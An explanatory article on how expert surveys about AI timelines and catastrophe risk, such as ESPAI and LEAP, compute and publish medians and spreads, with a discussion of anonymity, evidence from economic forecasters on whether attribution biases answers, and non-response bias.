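# Expert surveys on AI that publish only the median and the spread

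## What these surveys ask, what they publish and what they keep private

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) gather judgements from people who study, build or regulate AI systems, mostly as numbers such as a year, a percentage or a score. Journalists and policy analysts who quote the results usually give one figure, perhaps with a range, to summarise the answers of anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand people. Their readers don't learn the experts' names and often can't see the individual answers.

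The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the research project AI Impacts questions people who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

### From one answer to a published year

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2022) asks respondents to fill in how many years they expect to pass before there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts kept the question for the 2023 round.

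*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by AI Impacts, asked about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half of the people who got the question gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. To put both sorts of answer on one scale, AI Impacts fits a smooth rising curve, a cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. For a hypothetical respondent who answered 8, 25 and 58 years, the curve gives HLMI a chance of about 14% within 10 years, 38% within 20 and 75% within 40. Someone who gave those percentages in the other version would end up with nearly the same curve.

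AI Impacts then averages all the curves, 1,714 of them in 2023, and finds the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For the 2023 survey that year was 2047, which is the figure people quote. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, call it the survey's median. That is a fair label for the middle of the averaged curve, but 2047 is not the middle answer of the 1,714 people. The respondent who wrote 8, 25 and 58 contributes one part in 1,714 to the averaged curve, and readers see only one point on it.

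Other ESPAI answers go through less processing before publication. For example, each respondent gives a single percentage for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, and AI Impacts publishes the median and mean of these answers.

### Why anyone asks for guesses

These surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgements, usually as numbers, from people with relevant knowledge. It differs from asking a professor for a quote because respondents work from common definitions and the organiser combines their answers by a rule. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, describes two further precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Her team listened to test respondents think aloud while they filled in the form, and it randomly assigns respondents different wordings of some questions to see whether the wording affects the answers.

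Grace accepts much of the objection that AI researchers have no valid technical basis for forecasts of this kind. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist, but she still sees two reasons to ask researchers. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and a survey can show that claim to be false. Second, policymakers rely on guesses about the future whether or not they admit it, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide.

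A survey can show what researchers believe if it gets honest answers from a fair sample, even if the researchers are wrong. To guide policy, the answers must also be roughly correct, and there is much less evidence that they are. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no set of past forecasts with known outcomes against which to test the forecasters. They recommend that planners use forecasts to outline scenarios worth preparing for, without relying on the exact dates.

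### Ratings, dates and probabilities of harm

A quoted median can belong to any of three quite different kinds of question.

Some questions ask experts to rate what AI can do now. In the 2022 ESPAI form, respondents name the research area they have worked in longest and estimate what percentage of the distance to roughly human-level ability the area has covered since they joined it. This percentage is not a probability, and it concerns things that already exist, so an outsider can at least compare it with tests of current systems.

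Others ask for the date of a milestone, as the HLMI question does. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, tends to choose milestones that can be checked later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, on a benchmark that the evaluation organisation METR maintains. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 2037 for the general public.

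Some surveys also cover the probability of harm, and ESPAI does so in two ways. In one, respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they give a single probability for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity for each risk in their field, where "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths. One wave of LEAP covered global catastrophes, rising authoritarianism and cybercrime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

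Answers about extinction are nearly impossible to score. If humanity survives, that refutes neither the person who wrote 1% nor the person who wrote 40%. Experts also have the most reason to keep these answers from employers and colleagues, so the survey's privacy matters more for these questions than for ratings of today's software.

### The middle answer and the middle half

If five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or ordinary average, is 15.8%, because the one answer of 50% pulls it up. Answers to ESPAI's 2023 extinction question show a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

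The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. For these five answers, it runs from 3% to 20% under one common rule and from 2% to 35% under another that is equally accepted, because statisticians disagree about where to cut a list that doesn't divide evenly into quarters. The choice of rule hardly matters with a thousand respondents, but with five it can change how divided the panel looks, so a report on a small panel should name the rule it uses.

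If the most worried expert's estimate rises from 50% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.8%. The median stays the same, as does the interquartile range under the rule that gave 3% to 20%. A reader who has only the median and interquartile range cannot tell the two panels apart.

### Hidden from whom?

Organisers use "anonymous" for several different arrangements, which vary in who can link an answer to the person who gave it.

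In a strictly anonymous survey, nobody can link an answer to the person who gave it, not even the organiser. In a confidential survey, the organiser can make that link but promises not to disclose it. Attribution means publishing an answer under the respondent's name. Non-attribution means withholding only who gave which answer, so the names of the panel members can still be public.

On the consent page of the 2022 ESPAI form, AI Impacts told respondents, "We will publish summary results and release an anonymized dataset." It therefore committed from the start to publishing more than a median. It also told respondents that Grace would control their data, that colleagues and contractors who process the data might see it, and that public authorities could obtain it through a lawful order. The survey software would pass on each respondent's IP address, location and response timing. AI Impacts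 thus keeps names from the public but hides rather little from itself. This is confidentiality as defined above, and AI Impacts did not overpromise, because it promised anonymity only for the data it would publish.

Fellow panellists are a separate audience. ESPAI's procedure never shows respondents each other's answers. In a Delphi study the exchange is the point: the survey runs in rounds, and between rounds the respondents see a summary of the panel's answers, without names, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues gave their 272 experts histograms of the scores and the raw comments with the names removed. Many of those experts appear as authors of the paper, others appear in the acknowledgements, and some chose to stay unnamed. A panellist could thus know that a colleague had taken part, and read that colleague's comment, without knowing that the two belonged together. (Unless the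 colleague has a recognisable style, which academics often do.)

That study also shows how loosely people use the word "anonymous". Saeri and colleagues write that they collected all contributions anonymously, yet in later rounds the experts found their earlier answers already filled in, which requires some link between a respondent's rounds. A code without a name attached could provide that link, but the team recruited many of the experts by email, so the contributions were probably confidential rather than anonymous. The same goes for any panel that tracks individuals over time, including LEAP, because the organiser must match a forecaster's earlier and later forecasts to see whether she has changed her mind.

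Removing names from published answers protects respondents from strangers far more than from people who know them, such as employers. The 2022 ESPAI form includes questions about the research area a respondent has worked in longest and the number of years they have spent in it. If a published row included both answers, the head of a twelve-person laboratory might recognise an employee at once, while a stranger would learn nothing from them.

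### How much the public gets to see

Organisers can disclose results at roughly five levels, from most to least open. They can publish named answers, so that anyone can look up what a given expert thinks and later criticise her for it. They can name the panel members without saying who gave which score. They can release anonymised rows, a file in which each line holds one respondent's answers and no name. They can publish only subgroup summaries, with separate figures for, say, academics and company staff. The strictest form of aggregate-only reporting gives only the median and spread of the whole panel.

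Naming the panel shows readers who took part, while publishing anonymised rows shows how each respondent's answers fit together. Neither includes the other, and an organiser can do both. The comparison below covers four recent surveys. The last is a February 2026 poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival.

| Survey | What readers get | Level of disclosure |
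| --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI, 2023 round | Medians, means, some subgroup figures and a dataset of individual responses | Anonymised rows |
| MIT Delphi study, 2026 | Many panellists' names, panel means and medians, comments without names, a public data repository | Named panel with unattributed scores |
| LEAP, monthly reports | Separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public | Subgroup summaries |
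| Summit survey, 2026 | Mean, median, spread, lowest and highest answer, some comments without names | Median and spread, with an occasional subgroup comparison |

ESPAI has published more than summary statistics, though people who know it only from the news may not realise this. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the 2024 round in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gave a median of 10% for extinction or a comparable loss of control, a mean, and the shares of researchers above two thresholds. That is more than most coverage offers, but these are all summary statistics. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts offers the full dataset of anonymised responses for download and charts 800 randomly chosen answers to the question about long-run impacts, with one bar per person. It also breaks one result down by seniority: 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely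 bad" outcome, compared with 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field.

To fit more questions into a fifteen-minute survey, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, as Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ. Every row of the file therefore has planned gaps, and an outsider can compare one person's answers to two questions only if that person received both.

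The MIT Delphi study is harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues state on the same page that they reported contributions only in aggregate and that all data is publicly available. Both statements can be true if "all data" means the tables behind the charts. If it means one row per expert, the study belongs with ESPAI as well as in its current row. Their wording does not make clear which meaning they intended.

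The Summit survey's published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared publicly. The write-up gives summary statistics and a selection of comments without names. Read literally, their consent allowed the organisers to publish more than this, though the respondents may have agreed only to publication in this form.

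## Whether privacy makes experts answer differently

The usual reason for withholding names is that experts would otherwise answer less honestly. This argument assumes that some experts hold views that could hurt their standing with an employer, a funder or their peers. It also assumes that these experts give answers closer to what those people want to hear when their names are attached, but report what they believe when their names are withheld.

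Each premise can be false even if the others are true. An expert may hold no view that would harm her if it were known, or she may hold one and not care who knows it. She may also have persuaded herself of her employer's view years ago, in which case anonymity would not change her answer.

### A toy model of the pull

Suppose a respondent believes that the chance of some catastrophe is x, while the people around her expect to hear m. She dislikes misreporting and she dislikes standing out. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, and standing out weighs λ times as much as misreporting, she does best to report

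(x + λm) / (1 + λ)

These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how anyone behaves. At λ = 0 the expert reports what she believes. With x = 40% and m = 5%, she reports 22.5% at λ = 1, halfway between the two, and 13.75% at λ = 3.

The effect on a published result depends on where m comes from. In this example, the five experts again believe 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and each has λ = 1.

| What pulls on the panel | Reported answers (%) | Median | Middle half |
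| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1, 3, 5, 20, 50 | 5% | 3% to 20% |
| The panel's own median, 5% | 3, 4, 5, 12.5, 27.5 | 5% | 4% to 12.5% |
| An employer's line, 1% | 1, 2, 3, 10.5, 25.5 | 3% | 2% to 10.5% |

Pressure to answer close to the panel's own median halves the spread, from 17 points to 8.5, without changing the median. Readers then see the correct median but far more agreement than the experts really have. Pressure to match an employer's position of 1% also halves the spread, but it lowers the median to 3%.

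Experts on real panels work for different employers, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The median stays at 5% if only the two most worried experts work for the company with the 1% line, but falls to 3% if only the middle expert works there.

λ can also be negative, because some people gain from standing out. At λ = −0.2, an expert who believes 50% on a panel with a median of 5% reports 61.25%. A promise of privacy would make that panel's published spread narrower, whereas it would widen the spread of a panel that feels pressure to conform.

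### Economists who forecast under their own names

Much of the evidence on attribution comes from economists, whose forecasts of growth and interest rates appear under their names in magazines and newsletters. Croushore (2010), in *Philadelphia Fed Forecasting Surveys*, expects names to distort forecasts. Some forecasters may shade their numbers towards the consensus for fear of looking out of the mainstream, and others may make theirs stand out to get attention.

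*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy might publish something other than her best guess. Suppose everyone expects growth of 3%. One forecaster's private analysis points to 7%, and she gives it the same weight as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is 5%. Anyone who knows her method can infer from that forecast that her analysis pointed to 7%, and will judge her by how close 7% is to the true figure. Because she expects growth of 5%, she wants people to think her analysis pointed to 5%. They will infer that if she publishes 4%, so concern for her reputation moves her forecast towards what everyone already expected.

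Shading a forecast only misleads naive readers. Readers who understand the incentive stop taking forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once forecasters and readers have both adjusted, the forecasts are no longer shaded but are less precise. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) describe a forecaster who can credibly convey whether her analysis points above or below the common expectation, but not by how much. If AI experts behave like this, publishing their names with their answers gives readers less information, even where the average answer remains unbiased.

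Contests push forecasters away from the consensus. Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that prints dozens of forecasts with the forecasters' names, honours the previous year's most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Reporters have little reason to embarrass the least accurate one, so a long shot carries little risk, and a forecaster who is right along with thirty others gets hardly any attention.

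*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models this incentive among forecasters who all have the same information. They would all publish the same number if employers paid only for accuracy. If employers paid only for publicity, which forecasters who tie have to share, the forecasts would spread out in proportion to the probability of each outcome. For example, if everyone saw a 50% chance of 2% growth, a 30% chance of 3% and a 20% chance of 1%, half the forecasters would publish 2%, three in ten 3% and two in ten 1%. To readers, this spread would look like disagreement, even though the forecasters all held the same beliefs.

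Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth from the Blue Chip newsletter, covering 1976 to 1995. They reasoned that independent consultants depend on publicity, while economists at industrial companies forecast mainly for internal planning. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, against 0.37 for the industrial economists. That fits the model, but the evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. Independent consultants may use more unusual methods, or consulting may attract people who enjoy disagreeing. The type of employer also explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

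Marinovic and colleagues tried to measure the distortion using 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* printed for the years 1972 to 2004. From the noise in the forecasters' private information, they calculate that an honest forecaster would have given that information a weight of 0.13 and the common expectation a weight of 0.87. In the published forecasts, private information had a weight of 0.27. So if everyone expected growth of 3% and one forecaster's own analysis pointed to 8%, her honest forecast would have been about 3.7%, but she would have published about 4.3%. The published forecasts were roughly twice as far from the common expectation as honest ones would have been, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.5 in the toy model.

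Exaggeration shows up in a forecaster's errors. An honest forecaster's errors don't correlate with her forecasts, because if her high forecasts were regularly too high, she could improve them by lowering them. The correlation is negative if she herds and positive if she exaggerates. In the *Business Week* data it was 0.41. Laster and colleagues report a similar result from Ehrbeck and Waldmann's work on Treasury bill rates, where a forecaster's error grew by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points for every 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) she departed from the previous month's consensus.

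However, Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence would produce the same pattern as deliberate exaggeration. They also assume that forecasters start from the same expectation, and they suspect that dropping this assumption would lower their estimate of exaggeration. The distinction between exaggeration and overconfidence is crucial for a survey organiser, because confidentiality removes the motive to exaggerate for publicity but does not change the answer of an overconfident forecaster who believes her number.

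Attribution may also affect people differently over a career. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, finds that forecasters' predictions become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established, which he attributes to reputation. Marinovic and colleagues cite several studies in which less experienced stock analysts herd more, which makes sense if newcomers still have a reputation to earn. In a survey of AI researchers that reaches both doctoral students and famous professors, attribution could therefore push some answers toward the consensus and others away from it. This might change the median little, but its effect on the spread would be hard to predict.

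### When the employer cares about the answer

AI companies have a large stake in what people believe about AI, whereas an economist's employer seldom needs a growth forecast to be 2% rather than 3%. The closest parallels to AI companies' employees are therefore forecasters whose employers gain from a particular answer.

Ito's 1990 study, as Laster and colleagues summarise it, found that forecasters leaned towards exchange rates that would benefit their employers. Laster and colleagues looked for the same bias in growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey and found very little. Once forecasts above and below the consensus could cancel out, the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation. They don't treat this as a refutation of Ito's finding. Exporters and importers want different exchange rates, but no comparable conflict of interest divides the banks, manufacturers and consultants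 in the Blue Chip survey.

The evidence from stock analysts is less favorable to attribution. Analysts publish under their own names, and their firms may want investment-banking business from the companies they rate. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hong and Kubik in which analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. This is unusually direct evidence for the first premise because it shows employers rewarding a view for something other than accuracy. A later study by Hong and Kacperczyk used mergers of brokerage houses as a natural experiment and found that bias tended to fall as competition among analysts rose.

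Marinovic and colleagues also extend their model to a market that rewards optimism. The bias in forecasts then grows with the reward and shrinks as public information improves. Public information is decent about next year's economic growth but poor about when machines will outperform people at every task. If the model applies to AI forecasts at all, AI experts whose employers have a stake in the answer have more room for bias than economists do.

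The direction of the bias is less clear. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, so an employee who wants to agree with the boss would probably give an early date. A company might prefer its staff to sound reassuring about the risk of catastrophe, while a funder of safety research might be more willing to support people who sound alarmed. In a panel drawn from both groups, these distortions could offset each other and produce a sensible median by chance. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so pressure from employers, if any, has evidently not made everyone agree.

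Ito called the bias he found "wishful expectations", and according to Laster and colleagues he left open whether forecasters were wishing unconsciously or responding to incentives. The third premise depends on which it is. If forecasters bias their answers deliberately, a believable promise of privacy lets them stop. If they do it without noticing, their belief x has already moved towards m, and a confidential survey will record the biased belief. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence protects the choice of questions and the analysis, but it doesn't remove a bias respondents already have.

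### The same profession without names on the forecasts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter and does not reveal who made which forecast. It publishes a list of the participants and gives each forecaster a code number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts over time without knowing whose they are. Economists who write about the survey call this anonymity, but by the earlier definitions it is confidentiality.

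Tom Stark repeated Lamont's test on this survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). As Croushore notes, Lamont found distortion in a survey with names, but Stark found no such evidence in a survey without them. This is what we would expect if the argument for privacy is right. But the economists weren't randomly assigned to the surveys, which also differ in other ways. For example, *Business Week* collected its forecasts once a year, while the Philadelphia survey is quarterly. Stark links the conflicting results to a difference in the surveys' methods and suggests that a more general theory of forecasting could account for both.

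Marinovic and colleagues report a result that fits the argument less well. If economists exaggerate under their own names, as the *Business Week* estimate implies, their anonymous forecasts should be closer together. But when the three economists compared the Philadelphia survey with the survey that prints names, they found that the anonymous forecasts were even more dispersed. They suggest that forecasters may exaggerate more in the anonymous survey, and they say that this needs more careful investigation. Forecasters may instead herd when their names are published, which would support the case for privacy but contradict the *Business Week* estimate. Another possible explanation is that the two panels contain different people.

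Privacy may also change little because some experts reuse their public forecasts. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the confidential survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Producing a second forecast takes effort, and a forecaster may worry that the survey's editor would notice a mismatch. An AI researcher who has given her probability of catastrophe on a podcast has the same two reasons to repeat it on a confidential form. Privacy can make more difference for respondents who have never stated a figure in public. They presumably make up most of the respondents in a survey of thousands, but fewer of the prominent experts often recruited for small panels.

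A better test would compare forecasts that the same people make with and without their names attached. Marinovic and colleagues note that researchers can now see who is on the Philadelphia panel, and propose checking whether members' forecasts there match the ones they publish elsewhere. A close match would mean either that the published forecasts are honest or that the confidential ones aren't. A consistent gap would show that being named changes people's forecasts, and its direction would show whether it makes them herd or exaggerate.

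### Answers that nobody has to defend

Privacy may also make people careless. Marinovic and colleagues quote an earlier article in which Croushore concedes that anonymous forecasters can't claim credit for good forecasts and don't have to answer for bad ones. He adds that some economists think forecasters become less accurate as a result. The worry seems at least as serious for AI surveys, where a respondent may answer a question about human extinction partway through a fifteen-minute form and never hear about her answer again.

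Averaging many experts' answers, however, can reduce errors from carelessness but not errors from pressure that pushes everyone the same way. The earlier expert who believes 40% but reports 22.5% under pressure is off by 17.5 points. If her confidential answer is free of pressure but careless, and typically misses her considered view by 20 points in either direction, her named answer is a slightly better guide to her opinion. But with 400 experts like her, careless errors that are independent of each other would mostly cancel, and the average confidential answer would typically be within about a point of 40%. The average named answer would still be 22.5%, however many experts the organiser asked.

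By this arithmetic, a large survey should favour privacy, while a panel of ten has more reason to encourage careful thought. But the arithmetic assumes that people's errors are independent, and careless people tend to make similar ones, such as writing 50% when they mean "no idea" or picking a round number they remember from somewhere. A larger sample doesn't cancel these errors out, though it makes them look more authoritative.

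Accountability does not necessarily produce honesty either. Both distortions in the forecasting literature come from holding forecasters responsible for accuracy. Judging each forecaster on her own record encourages herding, and ranking forecasters against each other encourages exaggeration. In the combined model of Marinovic and colleagues, the two distortions cancel exactly only at one particular balance of these incentives, and the researchers have no reason to think that real forecasters face that balance.

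The Philadelphia survey hides forecasters' identities from the public but not from the organiser, who typically keeps them on the panel if their long-run accuracy is satisfactory. This holds them accountable for their records without making them answer to journalists after every miss. A strictly anonymous survey couldn't do this. Croushore's review of the research finds the survey's forecasts reasonably accurate overall, although the panel made long runs of errors in the same direction in the 1970s and 1990s and failed to adjust its growth forecasts properly when monetary policy changed. This record suggests that the forecasters don't fill in the forms at random, but it can't show whether they would have done better or worse if their names had been published with their forecasts.

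### From economists to AI experts

All the tests above require knowing the outcome, which economists learn within a year or two. A survey organiser who asks about extinction can't check whether high forecasts turn out too high, so she can't detect exaggeration or herding the way Marinovic and colleagues did.

The lack of an observable outcome also changes experts' incentives. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could ever observe the truth, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would all report the common expectation, because any departure from it would only reveal noise in their information. By this reasoning, such forecasters would herd completely if they answered a question about extinction under their own names. But the same chapter discusses a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole that points the opposite way. In that model, people know how good their own information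 is, and others judge them only by what they do, without seeing the outcome. They exaggerate because boldness looks like a sign of good information.

Both descriptions seem to fit AI experts some of the time, so we can't determine even the sign of λ from theory for the question where privacy presumably matters most.

Interviews give some support to the first premise, that insiders hold awkward views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Participants were anonymous by default and could review their quotes before publication. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research, which leading AI companies are trying to do, among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Going by the descriptions of their roles, 14 participants had never worked at one of those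 companies, so at least six of the 20 were current or former employees.

Some interviewees spoke quite freely. Asked what would happen if companies kept such systems to themselves, one research scientist at a leading AI company said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them." The same person might have answered more diplomatically on the record, but the interviews can't show what difference privacy made, because Field and colleagues offered everyone the same protection.

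They also found that researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth in AI capabilities more seriously than academics did. Employees may lean towards their employer's view even in private, people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such a company, or insiders may have seen things that academics haven't. Confidentiality would weaken only the first explanation, and only if employees knew they were doing it.

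Participants must also believe the promise. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, and their paper lists each person's type of employer and role. A researcher who recommended a colleague might well guess which quotes were the colleague's. A respondent who expects such guesses, or suspects her employer could obtain her answers, will feel much the same pressure as if her name were on the form. This matters even more when [the employer runs the survey].

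ESPAI's organisers could test this directly on AI experts with few changes to the survey. They already assign different question wordings at random, and could use the same method to tell one group that their answers would appear under their names and another that they wouldn't. In the toy model, pressure to follow an employer's position would shift the median, while pressure from peers would narrow the spread and a wish to stand out would widen it, both without moving the median. However, the organisers would have to tell people which group they were in before they answered, and some would then refuse to take part under their own names. If worried experts refused more often than the rest, the named group would look less worried even if every remaining answer were honest.

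## Who is asked, who answers and who agrees to be counted

An expert's view counts toward a published median only if the organiser invites her, she answers, and she lets the organiser report her answer. Surveys lose experts at all three steps. If the missing experts think differently from the rest, the median will be wrong even if every participant answered honestly. Statisticians call this error non-response bias when the people who ignored the invitation differ from those who answered.

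### The invitation list

ESPAI's organisers use a rule to decide whom to invite. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could contact who had published the year before at one of five conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Nobody had to judge who counts as an expert, and another team could rebuild the list. But the rule selects people who publish, and many of them are fairly new to their subject. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

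LEAP's organisers chose their panel instead, which let them include policy specialists and company staff who don't write conference papers. But this also means LEAP's median depends on who the organisers think is worth asking.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The AGI participants received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 72 of the 170 responses, because 65% of them replied, compared with 10% of the Greek members. The combined result therefore gives heavy, unplanned weight to people who had chosen to attend a conference about human-level machines.

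The Summit survey went only to people invited to a single event. Its respondents gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. ESPAI's median for a similar catastrophe was 10% in its 2024 round. The median Summit respondent expected a 50% chance by 2033 of AGI, which the survey defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The Summit's organisers warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already believe these risks deserve attention.

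The audience at a public event at Harvard University was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to a question adapted from ESPAI's 2023 form. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, while the median AI researcher in ESPAI had said 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who goes to such an event. It also lists a change in wording, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

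People who distrust ESPAI usually suspect that it over-represents people who are worried about AI. Sarma and colleagues are concerned that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful soon has a reason to predict early dates and a high risk.

### What a response rate guarantees

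In 2023, ESPAI reached researchers at 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. These respondents made up just under 13% of all the names on the original list.

The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, when, according to Portfolio, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 answers. The organisers then removed 472 respondents (23%) whom they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts criticises another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, for apparently excluding 20% of its completed forms. ESPAI excluded a larger share, but its exclusions have no obvious link to anyone's opinions.

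Such rates are normal. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. But a normal response rate can still leave the result very uncertain, as a little algebra shows.

Suppose a share r of the invited people answer, and we assume nothing about the rest. Line everyone up by the answer they gave or would have given. If all the silent people belong at the top of the line, the middle person is a respondent who stands 0.5/r of the way up the respondents' own line. If they all belong at the bottom, they fill the first 1 − r of the places, and the middle person stands (r − 0.5)/r of the way up the respondents' line. The median of all the invited people therefore lies between the respondents' quantiles

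(r − 0.5)/r and 0.5/r

where the 0.25 quantile, or 25th percentile, is the value with a quarter of the answers below it.

| Share who answer | Where the median of all invited people must lie among the respondents' answers |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | Between the 47th and 53rd percentiles |
| 80% | Between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles |
| Two thirds | Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is the interquartile range |
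| 60% | Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles |
| 50% | Between the lowest and the highest answer |
| 15% | Anywhere |

If fewer than half of the people invited respond, those who don't respond are a majority, and their answers could put the median anywhere, even outside the range of the answers received. This depends on the response rate rather than the number of respondents, so ESPAI's thousands of answers don't rule it out.

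The median can shift even if non-respondents differ from respondents far less than in the implausible worst case, where every non-respondent is more worried than every respondent, or less. On the 2023 question about long-run impacts, 42% of respondents gave less than a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. If 52% of non-respondents would have done the same, a difference of nine or ten percentage points, the median for both groups together would drop below the published 5%. It would rise to 10% if slightly more than 52% of non-respondents would have given a chance of at least 10%, compared with 38% of respondents.

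ESPAI's defence therefore has to rest on indirect evidence that the silent researchers think much like the others.

### What is known about the silent 85%

The organisers first tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they answered. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they paid respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The emails did carry the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitation, including those of groups known for worrying about AI, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

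In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts works out the worst case for the extinction questions, in which the least concerned respondents were the ones who left or skipped a question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, both of which are still 5%. This is the same bound as above, and it is tight here because r is close to 1. The bound is looser for 2022, when only 73% finished. For a question at the end of that form, the worst case goes down to about the 31st percentile.

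AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, others would have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This argument has some force, but someone who is most of the way through a survey that pays $50 may well finish it, even if she would never have opened it had she known what it asked. Another 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

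The 2024 invitation had a link where people could explain why they were declining. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace points out that even "don't have time" is hard to interpret, because a more worried person might have found the time.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited person, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

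These gaps do not seem to raise the risk figure. The median probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10% and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so their lower participation would make the published risk slightly too low and the forecast date slightly too late.

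However, Grace and colleagues also found that most of these traits had no significant association with people's forecasts, which limits what the comparison can prove. If citations and career stage don't predict what a researcher thinks about AI risk, a sample that matches the field on both can still be unrepresentative in its opinions.

In ESPAI's most persuasive test, respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise the alarm, so campaigners for AI safety can't have produced the 5%, even if they were especially keen to respond.

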